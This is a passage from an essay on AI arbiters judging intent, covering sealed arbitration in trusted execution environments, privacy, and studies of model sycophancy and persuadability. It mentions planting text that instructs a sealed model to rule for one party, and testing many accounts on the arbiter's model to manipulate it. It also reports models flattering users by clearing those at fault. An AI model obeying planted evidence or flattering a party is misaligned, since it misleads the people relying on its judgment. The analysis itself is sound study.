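Human rights law gives thoughts special protection. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. States may restrict how people act on a belief, but never their freedom to hold it. The UN's Human Rights Committee said in 1993 that nobody can be compelled to reveal their thoughts. In a 2021 report, Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's expert on freedom of religion or belief, argued that the right also forbids states to punish people for their thoughts or manipulate those thoughts.

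Courts have long inferred intent in criminal cases, but they punish a person for an act done with that intent, not for the thought alone. An arbiter should observe the same limit and not hold a contractor liable merely for a spiteful wish in his diary. The harder question is whether an arbiter may force him to hand over the diary. He has already written the thoughts down, but perhaps only because he believed nobody else would read them.

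In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It calls for strong protection of brain data and other measurements that could be used to infer mental states, such as eye movements. The recommendation is not binding, and its drafters were mainly concerned with devices attached to the body, not programs that read text messages.

### Words and brain scans

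One reason to treat text differently is that people choose their words. American constitutional law gives some weight to this. In *Fisher v. United States* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the right not to incriminate oneself does not protect the contents of papers that a person wrote voluntarily. In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), it had allowed police to take a suspect's blood but suggested that a compelled lie-detector test might be different, because it would use bodily responses, "whether willed or not", to determine guilt. On this view, a brain scan takes something from a person, whereas a court that reads a diary uses only what the writer chose to express.

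That works well for what a text says. If the contractor wrote "she's only angry, but this is my excuse to leave", he chose to express that thought, although not to the arbiter. It works less well for what a model can extract from thousands of harmless messages. The Reddit user who mentioned a hook turn chose to complain about traffic, not to reveal a home city. Analysing a person's messages for signs of depression or resentment resembles a scan in that it also uses responses the writer did not intend to give.

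Today's brain scans also depend on cooperation. In 2023 Jerry Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin reconstructed the gist of stories that volunteers were hearing or imagining. They first had to train the system on about 16 hours of brain recordings from each volunteer. The system failed on people it had not been trained on, and volunteers could defeat it by thinking about something else. People have no similar defence against analysis of messages that are already on a company's servers.

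Reading text can therefore be as invasive as scanning a brain. An arbiter could reasonably treat a short, relevant message much like any other document, but a psychological profile drawn from someone's whole history more like a brain scan.

### How a sealed arbiter would work

Some computer scientists think AI could reduce this loss of privacy by replacing a human reader. A human arbitrator who reads the homeowner's medical questions cannot forget them, but an engineer can erase everything a program has read.

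In 1982 Andrew Yao asked how two millionaires could find out which of them was richer without revealing their fortunes. Cryptographers have solved this and many similar problems, but their methods require an exactly specified calculation, and nobody can write an exact formula for bad faith. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (2025), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues proposed using a capable AI model as a trusted go-between. The model would keep no memory between uses, and strict controls would limit what information could enter and leave.

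Applied to the trench dispute, such a system might work like this:

1. The parties agree on the exact version of the model, the question and the permitted answers. They might ask, "Did the contractor know that the homeowner was only ending the argument?" and allow only "yes", "no" and "not proved".
2. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose contents the operator is not supposed to be able to read.
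3. The hardware issues a signed statement identifying the software inside, and each party's computer checks it before sending anything.
4. Each party encrypts its records so that only this software can open them.
5. The model reads the records and answers the question. A filter blocks anything except a permitted answer.
6. The system erases the records and the model's working.

*NDAI Agreements* (2025), by Matthew Stephenson, Andrew Miller and colleagues, applies a similar arrangement to the sale of inventions. An inventor cannot easily sell an idea without describing it, but an investor who hears the description may use it without paying. Under the proposal, the two sides send AI agents into a trusted execution environment, where the inventor's agent reveals the idea and the agents negotiate a price. The investor pays and receives the idea if the agents agree; otherwise the system deletes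 everything and the investor learns nothing. In their economic model, this can remove the inventor's reason to hold back information.

The arrangement suits a sale better than a dispute, because either side of a sale can refuse the price and be no worse off. An investor who buys also gets to see the invention. A contractor who loses before a sealed arbiter must pay even if he rejects the decision, and he never sees the evidence behind it.

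Sealing the arbiter would help most with disclosure. It would also help third parties a good deal, since no human would learn about the sister's divorce. It would reduce the risk in collecting records but not remove it. In October 2025 researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to steal secrets from trusted environments on Intel and AMD processors. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which an arbitration provider or its cloud company would have. The parties could also tamper with the evidence. The contractor might add a fake diary entry, or text that instructs the model to find in his favour, and the homeowner would have no chance to notice because the evidence is sealed.

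The model would still infer what the homeowner was thinking. If she objects to anyone or anything judging her private thoughts, deleting them afterwards will not reassure her much. She would also still have a reason to be careful in her diary, because she could lose the case over what it contains.

### What the verdict gives away

A finding of bad faith reveals a conclusion about someone's mind, however well the system protects the evidence for it. If the sealed system returns "yes" to the question about what the contractor knew, the homeowner learns the most damaging fact in his records without seeing any of them.

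The provider could publish only the sum a contractor has to pay, but this may not hide much. If the rules allow an extra £5,000 only for bad faith, then an award of £5,000 reveals that the arbiter found bad faith. Suppose the rules also allow the same sum for finishing late. In 100 similar disputes, the arbiter finds that ten contractors acted in bad faith and that 30 others were merely late, and orders all 40 to pay. Someone who sees one of these awards should put the chance that the arbiter found bad faith at 25%, up from 10% before seeing it. This makes the ten who acted in bad faith harder to identify, but it also casts suspicion on the 30 who were only late.

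Repeated questions would reveal more. A company in frequent disputes with the same customer could bring weak claims just to learn what the system finds in that customer's records. A provider could prevent some of this by limiting how many questions a party may ask and by requiring outside evidence of bad faith before the system reads anything private.

### Answering evidence that nobody may see

A person accused of bad faith needs to know why. If the contractor learned that the finding rested on a message to his brother, he might be able to show that it was a joke or about another customer. With only a "yes", he can't correct even an obvious misunderstanding.

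British courts have faced this problem with secret intelligence. *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009) concerned suspected terrorists who were under strict controls because of evidence they could not see. Security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, could read and challenge the evidence on their behalf but generally could not discuss it with them. The House of Lords held that this was unfair unless the suspects knew enough about the allegations to give the advocates effective instructions. Two years later, in *Al Rawi v Security Service*, the UK Supreme Court refused to let judges use secret evidence in an ordinary civil trial without Parliament's authority. Wanting to keep a diary private seems a weaker reason for secrecy than national security.

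Arbitration has a similar safeguard. Under the New York Convention of 1958, which most countries have joined, a court can refuse to enforce a foreign award if the losing party was "unable to present his case". A party who lost because of evidence he never saw would have a serious argument under that rule.

A finding about the contractor's mind will usually rest mostly on his own records, so the system could show him the passages it relied on without telling him anything new about himself. He could then explain them. It is harder to explain the decision to the homeowner if she loses. If the system finds that the contractor honestly thought the contract was over, she may want to point out that he wrote the crucial message a day later, but she can do that only if she sees some of his private records. A summary or a special advocate would give her part of what she needs, but each would also reduce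 his privacy.

Deletion also prevents anyone from checking a finding against the evidence for it. In the Quebec case, Justice Sheehan discovered the invented authorities by reading the arbitrator's reasons, which he could not have done if the arbitrator had answered only "yes". Missing data can also hurt the accused. At the first Palisades trial, the defence pointed out that one phone network had already discarded its records when investigators asked for them, so other people near the fire might have gone unnoticed. The AI Act's logging duties are also hard to reconcile with a system that erases everything. A provider could keep an encrypted copy that only a reviewing court could open, but the private records would still exist, and a prosecutor or another opponent could ask a court to open them for a different case.

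## How people change their behaviour under each standard

Most people never appear before an arbiter, but they still act with some idea of how one would judge them, so changing the standard changes what they have reason to do. If an arbiter will consider only how a text reads, the sender has a reason to word it carefully, and if it will look for the intent behind the text, the sender also has a reason to manage the evidence of that intent. Some people will then write less to protect their privacy, while others may write more, with the arbiter in mind.

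### Evidence made for the arbiter

Under the German rule on mistakes, a farmer who sells his flax and regrets it when the price doubles might phone the buyer, sounding shocked, and pretend he has only just noticed that the contract covers his whole crop. He would gain nothing by pretending under a pure observer standard.

The contractor could do the same in writing. Before leaving the trench, he might tell his chatbot, "She's ended the contract, so I suppose I have to go", although he knows she has not. An arbiter would later find what looks like a private thought from before the dispute. Prosecutors in the Palisades Fire case said Rinderknecht asked his question about a cigarette to create this kind of record. Private notes are good evidence of intent mainly because their writers expect nobody else to read them, so they become worse evidence once people know arbiters read them.

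People can also avoid learning facts that would count against them. In the 1990s Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, copied a French firm's deep fryer. It then asked a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, but did not tell him about the copying. He wrote back that he had found no problem. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court treated the company as having known about the patent, because it had believed there very probably was one and had deliberately avoided finding out. A manager who makes sure that bad news never reaches him is harder to catch, because he has nothing to suspect.

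A person with mixed motives can also give a favourable account of them without lying. The contractor may have left partly because the homeowner's text upset him and partly because another customer had offered him a better job. If he mentions only the text, everything he says is true.

AI models may be easy to satisfy here, since they already tend to favour charitable explanations. Wu and Shi also found that Gemma's ratings reflected a motive when the story stated it. Gemma rated Dr Bauer as more hostile when the story said that he wanted to harm his colleague than in any version without that sentence. But a story's narrator has no stake in the outcome, so this does not show that Gemma would have accepted Bauer's own account of his motives.

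### Following the rules in bad faith

An observer standard encourages people to follow the expected form, whatever their aim. In 1972 British railway workers in a pay dispute followed their rule book to the letter, and the trains ran late or not at all. A passenger watching one of them carry out his checks would have seen a conscientious employee. In *Secretary of State for Employment v ASLEF (No 2)*, the Court of Appeal held that the workers were breaking their contracts. Lord Denning thought their intent to disrupt the railway made the conduct wrong.

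This kind of bad faith is usually easier to detect than a false or selective account of intent. The railway workers did not hide their aim. Even when people do, outsiders can see that they have suddenly started following rules closely, although an arbiter who applies a strict observer standard may have no power to act on it. The contractor's staged note is harder to detect, but an arbiter can check it against his bank records, his messages to other people and what he did next. His selective account of his motives is probably the hardest to expose, because it contains nothing false and he may half believe it.

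### One side of a quarrel

Two parties can give an arbiter conflicting accounts of what happened, but only the one being judged can say from experience what he was thinking. The arbiter therefore has a one-sided account of his thinking, much like a chatbot whose user describes a quarrel and asks who was right.

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. A human reply blamed the poster, because visitors should take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o gave more weight to the poster's good intention than to the rubbish left in the tree, answering, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable". On average, the models cleared the poster in 42% of the cases where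 the forum had found the poster at fault.

A larger study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), put that figure at 51% for eleven models. In one of its experiments, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either agreeable or more critical. Those who got the agreeable one rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, and they trusted the chatbot more. The experiment did not test whether people's memories of their own intentions had changed. But a contractor who discusses a dispute with an agreeable chatbot may afterwards describe his good intentions more confidently, without any plan to deceive.

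The forum's verdicts are only its users' opinions, so a model that disagrees with them is not necessarily wrong. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) used a test that relies less on them. They gave four models 1,000 quarrels, each told once by each side, and allowed the models to answer only that the teller was at fault or was not. The table shows the share of quarrels in which a model told both sides they were not at fault. Developers reach a model through a programming interface, without the instructions that a company adds to its consumer app.

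| Model | Consumer app | Developer access |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |

Some of these answers may be defensible, because the models had no other way to indicate that neither person had done much wrong. But DeepSeek's results nearly doubled or halved depending on how the researchers accessed it, and the merits of the quarrels can't easily explain that difference. A provider would have to test the exact system it planned to use.

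Models do not accept every claim of innocence. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, added single sentences to the teller's account in 2,939 quarrels from the same forum and compared the verdicts of four models from 2024 and 2025. Adding "I don't think I did anything wrong here" raised the share of verdicts that blamed the teller alone by 1.9 percentage points. Saying that the other person had done this kind of thing before worked better for the teller. A party who wants to look good therefore does better to make a damaging claim about his opponent, which the models could not check, than to protest his own good faith.

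The way the story was told mattered more than these additions. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold the same conflict from another point of view or without the forum's usual phrasing, 24% of verdicts changed, compared with 7.5% after trivial edits. The task also mattered. In a smaller sample, the models blamed the teller alone in 38% of cases when they had to give a verdict before explaining it, but in 9% when they could reply freely. An arbiter has to give a verdict, so studies of chatbots giving advice probably exaggerate how lenient it would be.

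### What a defendant's statement changes

A party before an arbiter can usually make a statement, and may use it to explain what he meant. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Cho-Ying Wu (2026) tested how such statements affect simulated jurors. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 criminal cases in which the defendant had a plausible excuse, such as self-defence or duress, and a practising lawyer checked them. It also wrote statements of about fifteen sentences, in which defendants justified themselves, expressed remorse or appealed to the jurors' feelings. Twenty models, playing twelve jurors with different backgrounds and politics, then decided the cases with and without the statement. Wu scored their 432,000 decisions from 0 for an acquittal to 15 for the most serious crime.

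Reading a defendant's statement left the severity of the verdict unchanged in 68% to 86% of decisions, depending on the model. When the severity changed, it often increased. Fifteen of the twenty models gave harsher verdicts on average, although the average changes were small, from 0.55 points more lenient for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.59 points harsher for Qwen3. Some simulated jurors took remorse as an admission of guilt. In most models, a defendant whose background suited the juror's politics gained more from a statement than one who was merely emotional or remorseful, and defendants can choose which parts of their background to mention.

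Wu also asked twelve people without legal training to decide 25 of the cases. Much like the models, they kept the same verdict 70% of the time, became more lenient 13% of the time and harsher 17%. When they became harsher, it was most often because they saw remorse as evidence of guilt, as it was with the models. This was a small check, and the simulation left out cross-examination, discussion among jurors, and anything a face or voice might convey. The models also made only one decision for each combination of case, juror and statement, so some individual changes may be due to chance.

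Despite these results, statements may still help someone manipulate an arbiter, because GPT-5.4 wrote each one without first seeing how the jurors would react. According to Wu, some lawyers already use simulated juries to revise their strategy and the message they bring to court. A party with access to the arbiter's own model could test fifty accounts of his motives on it and file the one that worked best, which he couldn't do with the human judge deciding his case.

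### How far a better advocate can sway a model

Skilled argument can affect a decision under either standard. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured this with fifteen real appeals on which the human judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four AI models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty AI judges, some of them the same model set to use more or less reasoning, decided 24,000 trials in total. Each trial had two different advocates, randomly assigned to opposing sides. If the quality of the argument had made no difference, every advocate would have won about half the time.

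The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to just over 90% of trials, depending on the judge. For the large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the range was about 66% to 79%. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest figure, probably because it was deciding partly at random rather than judging independently. It changed its decision 58% of the time when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, compared with 11% to 18% for the large commercial models.

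Hearing both sides protects a judge from some of this influence. In another test, each judge decided the cases without any arguments, then read an argument for the opposite result. Between 7% and 93% of decisions changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, switched in 11% of trials when it saw the argument in a new session, and in 55% when the conversation included its own earlier decision and a user then argued against it. A provider that lets a party respond to a draft award should probably use a new session to consider the response.

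A good judge should sometimes change his mind after hearing a better argument. Suttle and Lillis could not tell whether the models' changes were improvements, because the cases had no agreed right answer. They found some evidence that legal substance mattered as well as style, since advocates who had seen the arguments from the real case did slightly better. They did not test experienced human judges, who may also favour good advocates. They told their advocates to be honest, and both sides argued from the same facts, so the experiment shows that a party with a better advocate has an advantage, but not how a model would respond to someone who misrepresents his own intent.

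### Whether people can know in advance how they will be judged

People can obey a rule only if they can work out what it requires before they act. Lawyers call this fair notice, and it seems to favour the observer standard. Before the homeowner sends "I'm done", she can reread it, ask a friend how it sounds, or think about how the contractor has taken similar texts. A reasonable observer would later rely on much the same information. It is harder for her to predict how a model will infer her state of mind from two years of messages, searches and chatbot history, because she does not know which records it will see, and the version that reads them may not exist yet.

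The experiments on quarrels and advocates add to this worry, because verdicts changed with the story's point of view and the order of the arguments. But those experiments did not isolate judgments about intent, and an AI arbiter applying an observer standard might be just as inconsistent. The observer standard's advantage for the homeowner is that she can check her reading of the text against other people's, whereas her friends cannot tell her what a model will infer from her private notes.

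Defenders of the subjective standard can reply that people don't need to predict the model, because they know what they mean. A rule against deliberately misleading the other side is easy to obey, since people generally know when they are doing it. An observer standard can be harder on someone who doesn't realise how he sounds, such as a builder writing in his second language. The US Supreme Court accepted a version of this reply in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), which concerned a local licensing rule for shops selling items for use with illegal drugs. The court said that requiring a guilty state of mind can make a vague law fairer, because it helps ensure people have notice that their conduct is forbidden.

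The reply seems right about deliberate wrongdoing. It works less well when the person has no settled intention, which may have been true of the homeowner when she texted in anger. It is also little help to the contractor, who has to decide whether to stay on the site without knowing what she intended.

It also depends on the arbiter being accurate. The homeowner knows her own intent, so she knows whether she has obeyed the rule, but not whether the arbiter will agree. Any arbiter will misjudge some honest people, and she could be one of them. She might then write notes to prove her good faith, just as a dishonest person would, making it harder for the arbiter to tell the two apart.

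## Which standard an AI arbiter could apply to which question

An AI arbiter could use different standards for different questions, as legal systems do. It would need exact instructions, because a model told only to "take intent into account" could do so in several ways and reach different results. A provider could choose among these five rules:

| Rule | What decides the case |
|---|---|
| Observer-only | What a reasonable person in the recipient's position would have understood, or what a reasonable person in the actor's position would have done |
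| Subjective | What the person who spoke or acted actually meant, knew or believed |
| Known-intent | The same as observer-only, unless the other party knew what the speaker or actor really meant, in which case the real meaning governs |
| Two-stage | What the person actually believed about the facts, and then whether a reasonable person with that belief would find the conduct acceptable |
| Chosen | Whichever of the other four rules the parties agreed on before the dispute |

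The known-intent rule is close to Article 8 of the UN sales convention, and the two-stage rule extends the test for dishonesty from *Ivey*.

### The case for and against each rule

The observer-only rule protects people who have to act on what they can see and hear. It also takes less work to apply and intrudes less on privacy, because the arbiter mostly needs material that both sides already have. But it rewards someone who notices a misunderstanding and exploits it, such as a mechanic who knows the customer meant tyres and fits brakes anyway.

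Under the subjective rule, people are not bound by promises they did not mean to make or blamed for dangers they did not see. But a dispute usually involves two people, who may understand the same words differently. Suppose the homeowner meant to end only the argument, and the contractor honestly and reasonably thought she had ended the job. If her meaning governs, he broke the contract by acting on what he thought she meant. The rule also gives both sides the most reason to demand each other's private records.

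The known-intent rule avoids both results. Someone who knew what the other person meant was not relying on how the words sounded, so he loses nothing he was entitled to. But his knowledge is also a private state of mind, so anyone about to lose under the observer standard can allege that the other side secretly knew the intended meaning, and ask to see private records such as a diary.

An arbiter can sometimes work out what the parties meant from the documents they share. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked readers to predict it from the rest. Lay people were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time and AI models 88%. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when it was unusual, though still better than the lawyers. A reasonable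 observer would also expect the normal term, so the models' accuracy on those terms is limited evidence that they can infer actual intent, which matters most when the parties wanted something unusual.

The two-stage rule suits accusations because the arbiter judges a person on the facts as he saw them, without letting him decide what counts as honest. It is much less suitable for deciding who pays for an accident, because it could excuse someone like Menlove at his neighbour's expense.

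When the parties choose the rule, they can decide how much privacy to give up for a more accurate decision. *Don't Kill the Baby* (2024) argues that an AI arbitrator chosen by contract could meet the parties' own standards of fairness. This depends on both parties having really agreed, which is often doubtful when one side wrote the contract.

### Adding up the costs

A provider could compare rules by estimating what each would cost per dispute:

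total cost = (chance of a wrong finding × harm it does) + privacy loss + cost of people's adaptations + cost of deciding

Parties can adapt by staging evidence and being guarded in their private notes. A finding is wrong if the party who should have won loses, so someone must first decide which facts should matter. The two examples below use invented figures and assume that actual intent should matter, the assumption most favourable to opening private records.

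In the first case, a customer wants £80 back for a faulty jacket. The seller wrote "I'll sort it out", which the customer took as a promise of a refund. The seller says he meant a repair.

| Refund claim | Observer-only, shared messages | Subjective, private records |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong finding | 15% | 10% |
| That chance × £80 | £12 | £8 |
| Privacy loss | £0 | £15 |
| Adaptations | £1 | £2 |
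| Deciding | £2 | £3 |
| Total | £15 | £28 |

The observer-only rule is cheaper, and would remain so even if the private records gave the right answer every time, because the subjective rule would still cost £20. The subjective rule would be cheaper only if its privacy loss fell below £2 or if the observer-only rule were wrong more than 31% of the time.

In the second example, a builder took a £20,000 deposit and never started work. The customer says the builder never intended to start, while the builder says he ran out of money.

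| Fraud accusation | Observer-only, shared evidence | Two-stage, private records |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong finding | 20% | 10% |
| That chance × £50,000 | £10,000 | £5,000 |
| Privacy loss | £0 | £2,000 |
| Adaptations | £500 | £1,000 |
| Deciding | £500 | £1,500 |
| Total | £11,000 | £9,500 |

Here the two-stage rule is cheaper, because a mistake does so much harm that halving the error rate saves more than the loss of privacy costs. It would no longer be cheaper if it were wrong more than 13% of the time, or if its privacy loss rose above £3,500.

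The £50,000 is an average of the harm from two kinds of mistake. Suppose branding an honest builder a fraud does £80,000 of harm and clearing a dishonest one does £20,000. The average harm is £50,000 if half of all accusations are true. If only one in ten is true, most mistakes fall on honest builders, and the expected harm from errors under the two-stage rule rises from £5,000 to £7,400 a case. An arbiter that rejected every accusation without reading anything would then do only £2,000 of harm a case. On these figures, an accusation must be about 48% likely to be true before opening the records costs less than rejecting it. An arbiter should therefore ask for other evidence of fraud before it reads anything private.

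The sum leaves out who bears each cost. It counts £15 of lost privacy the same whether it falls on the seller or on a sister he mentioned in a message, and it counts £80 the same for a rich customer and a poor one. It also omits the value of being heard. *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*, by Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy, reviews research on how people regard AI in this field, much of it older than current language models. People tended to value AI for accuracy and consistency, and humans for empathy and the chance to tell their side. In one study, however, people considered an algorithm less fair than a human judge mainly because they doubted its accuracy, which explained 29% of the difference. The lack of a chance to speak explained only 2%.

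### The open trench under each rule

The trench dispute shows how far the rules differ. Suppose that an arbiter somehow knew all of the following:

- The homeowner and the contractor had been texting about whether to carry on with the job, so a reasonable contractor would have taken "Do what you like, I'm done" to end it.
- The homeowner told her chatbot that she was only done with arguing.
- The contractor told his chatbot that she was obviously just angry, but that her text gave him an excuse to leave a bad job.
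- He also wrote that nobody would use the path before morning. He was sincere, but a reasonable contractor would have seen the risk and put up a barrier.
- By "You'll regret this" he meant that he would sue her for unpaid work.

The homeowner also accuses him of bad faith and wants extra damages for it.

| Question | Observer-only | Subjective | Known-intent | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was he entitled to stop work? | Yes | No | No | No |
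| Was he careless to leave the trench open? | Yes | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Was his last text a threat? | No | No | No | No |
| Did he leave in bad faith? | No | Yes | No | Yes |

On the first question, the observer-only rule lets him rely on a meaning he knew was wrong. The known-intent and two-stage rules both prevent this, but they would treat an honest mistake differently. If her text had plainly been about the argument and he had sincerely misread it, the known-intent rule would hold him to the plain meaning. The two-stage rule would probably excuse him, leaving her with a half-finished job because he read carelessly.

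Under the subjective rule, he is not careless in leaving the trench open, because he saw no danger. He is probably not careless under the two-stage rule either, since a reasonable person who was sure nobody would come might not put up a barrier. Under the known-intent rule, he is careless, because leaving a trench open is not a message and so has no hidden meaning for anyone to know.

The last text is not a threat under any of the four rules, because he meant a lawsuit and that is a natural way to read it. The results would differ if, just before sending it, he had shouted that he would smash her windows. The text would then be a threat under the observer-only rule, and also under the known-intent rule unless she knew he meant a lawsuit. It would still not be a threat under the subjective rule. Under the two-stage rule, the result would depend on whether he realised how she would take it.

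The accusation of bad faith shows a weakness in the known-intent rule. An onlooker would see a man taking a text literally, and the exception would apply only if the homeowner had known what he was really doing. She did not, so he would be cleared because he hid his intent. Under the two-stage rule, he would be found in bad faith because he believed the job was still on, and ordinary people would call it dishonest to pretend otherwise. The subjective rule would normally give the same result, but it might clear him if he sincerely thought that such tricks were fair.

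When the parties choose the rule, the answers depend on their choice. If their contract had named the observer-only rule, he could have stopped work and would owe nothing extra for bad faith. That choice would not have bound the injured driver, who signed nothing and could still sue in court.

A different rule for each kind of question seems best. The known-intent rule suits the meaning of her text, because it protects a contractor who relies on what he reads but not one who knows she meant something else. The observer-only rule suits the question of the trench injury, since somebody has to pay for it, and the effect of his last text on her. The two-stage rule suits the accusation of bad faith, because that accusation condemns him. Applied to the facts above, these rules would find that he broke the contract, was careless and acted in bad faith, but did not threaten anyone.

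### Who may ask for the chatbot logs

A real arbiter would have to decide whether to open the logs. Under this arrangement, it never needs them to judge the trench. A text from the delivery company would show whether he knew someone was coming, and his private opinion of the danger is irrelevant. The arbiter doesn't need the logs to judge his last text either. If the homeowner thinks he committed a crime, she can go to the police, who would need legal authority to search his records.

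The contractor's log could matter to the meaning of the homeowner's text and to the accusation of bad faith. The homeowner should have to request it, because she is alleging that he knew what she meant, and she should first have to produce some outside evidence. Suppose a neighbour shows her a message the contractor sent an hour *before* her text, promising to start work at the neighbour's house the next morning. That suggests he had already decided to leave. The arbiter could then read only what he wrote about this job between that message and his departure, perhaps inside a sealed system. If he refuses to share the log, the arbiter should decide on the other evidence and not treat his refusal as proof, because he may be protecting something unrelated.

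The arbiter has no reason to require access to the homeowner's log, since the contractor never saw her note. The contractor might ask for the log to show that she did mean to end the job, but he doesn't need it because her words already support him.

Either of them may want to volunteer a log. The contractor, for example, might offer a passage in which he says he thought the job was over. The arbiter should then require everything he wrote about the quarrel that day, so that he cannot pick one helpful line, and should check it against records he could not have staged. The homeowner should see any passage that decides the case against her.

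### What it takes to agree on a standard

Businesses may soon write some of these choices into their contracts. Arbel and Hoffman propose "Choice of Model" clauses, which would name the AI model that fills gaps in a contract and the procedure for using it. They compare these clauses to ones that name a dictionary. Their sample clause refers any dispute about a missing or ambiguous term to the named model first.

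A clause choosing a standard of judgment would go further, because it would change which facts matter and which records the other side may read. It would have to cover the meaning of messages, care and bad faith separately. It should also specify the version of the model. If a clause names a model without a version, Arbel and Hoffman would apply later versions automatically. That looks risky, because an update changed who won some of the disputes at the crypto exchange Lemon.

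Arbel and Hoffman expect careful parties under such clauses to run a draft contract through the chosen model before signing, to see how it would fill each gap. If they then leave a gap, both may be content with the model's answer, or one may dislike it but keep quiet because raising the point could kill the deal. A court that treats every silence as agreement would be wrong about the party who disliked the answer.

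Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, doubt that any experiment can show that a model interprets legal texts correctly, because nobody has access to a true legal meaning to check it against. Arbel and Hoffman answer that they knew what their hidden terms said. That works for terms the parties wrote, but it is weaker evidence about matters the parties never considered, and it does not test whether a model can recognise bad faith. People who choose a model to judge bad faith would be agreeing to use it although nobody has measured how accurately it does so.

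For consent to a standard to be real, each party should at least:

1. know which rule applies to which kind of question, preferably from sample disputes decided under each rule;
2. know which private records the other side could ask for, and when;
3. be able to refuse the clause and still get the job, the loan or the account;
4. be subject to the same rule as the other side.

Standard-form contracts usually fail the first of these conditions. Sommers (2024) surveyed 1,071 American adults for *What do consumers understand about predispute arbitration agreements?* and found that over 97% had opened an account with a company that requires arbitration, such as Netflix or a phone company. Most did not know they had agreed to arbitration. Over 92% had never based a decision to use a product or service on whether its terms included an arbitration clause. People who don't notice that they have given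 up going to court are unlikely to notice a sentence about whose state of mind will count.

Unequal bargaining power undermines the third condition. Heller, a food delivery driver, had accepted Uber's standard contract, which sent disputes to arbitration in the Netherlands. Lerners' *Heller v. Uber in the SCC, Part 3* explains that he would have had to pay US$14,500 to start a case. In *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020), a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada refused to enforce the clause because it was unconscionable, which requires both unequal bargaining power and a bargain that unduly favours the stronger side or harms the weaker one. McCarthy Tétrault, a Canadian law firm, notes that a standard form does not prove unequal power by itself, but that Heller could only take the contract or leave it. The clause also did not mention the fees.

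A clause that sets the standard could also favour one side in less obvious ways. A company might have the arbiter judge its own promises by what it intended and its customers' promises by how they sounded. Even a clause with identical words for both sides can favour the company. If each side must hand over private messages on request, the customer gives up candid messages, while the company gives up emails that its lawyers have taught its staff to write carefully. Unlike a customer with one dispute, a company with thousands can also work out which rule wins more of them.

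If people had to choose a rule only after a dispute began, they would pay attention to the choice, but each side could guess which rule would help it, so they might never agree. It would be better to apply the default rules question by question, and let the parties depart from them only through a separate agreement that either can refuse without penalty. Two building firms with lawyers could agree to a different rule when they sign their contract, but a homeowner should probably have to confirm the change after the dispute starts, especially if it opens her private records.

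### AI mediators and motives

A mediator can use a guess about someone's motives more freely than an arbiter, because nobody loses a case over it. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professional mediators for *MedAIting with the Mediators*. One retold a parable from mediation textbooks in which two people fight over an orange, but one wants the pulp and the other the rind, so both can have what they want. An AI mediator might guess that the homeowner mainly fears a claim from the injured driver, while the contractor mainly fears for his reputation. It could then ask each of them privately, and they could correct it if the guess was wrong.

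There is some evidence that AI is good at estimating people's preferences and attitudes. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026), 38 students prepared for a simulated quarrel between housemates by talking to either an AI or a professional human mediator. The AI's estimates of the students' preferences and attitudes had 36% less error than the human mediators' estimates. But 36.6% of its messages affirmed what the student had said, compared with 18.9% of the human mediators' messages. After talking to the AI, students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important on average, while those who talked to a human rated them as less important. New instructions cut the AI's share of affirming messages to 16.8%.

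Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested a mediator during a quarrel. 164 people played an online seller arguing with an angry buyer, played by GPT-4o, about a refund and some hostile reviews. The mediator could see what each side cared about most. The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for untrained human mediators. Sellers' messages were also less negative after the AI stepped in. However, someone walked away in 47% of the disputes with an AI mediator, 54% of those with no mediator and 58% of those with a human one, and these differences could be due to chance.

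People may reveal more once they have settled the main terms. A buyer in a hurry, for example, has good reason to hide the urgency while the price is open, but much less once it is fixed. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) had pairs of people negotiate the sale of a web address. In some pairs, after the two sides had agreed on a price, GPT-4.1 interviewed each in confidence and proposed a new deal, which replaced the old one only if both accepted. Both sides accepted in 65 of 75 pairs. The proposals almost never changed the price, but added terms such as payment dates and who would handle the transfer. People who got a proposal were also more satisfied, by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale, though that may partly reflect the extra attention, because the comparison group had no interview.

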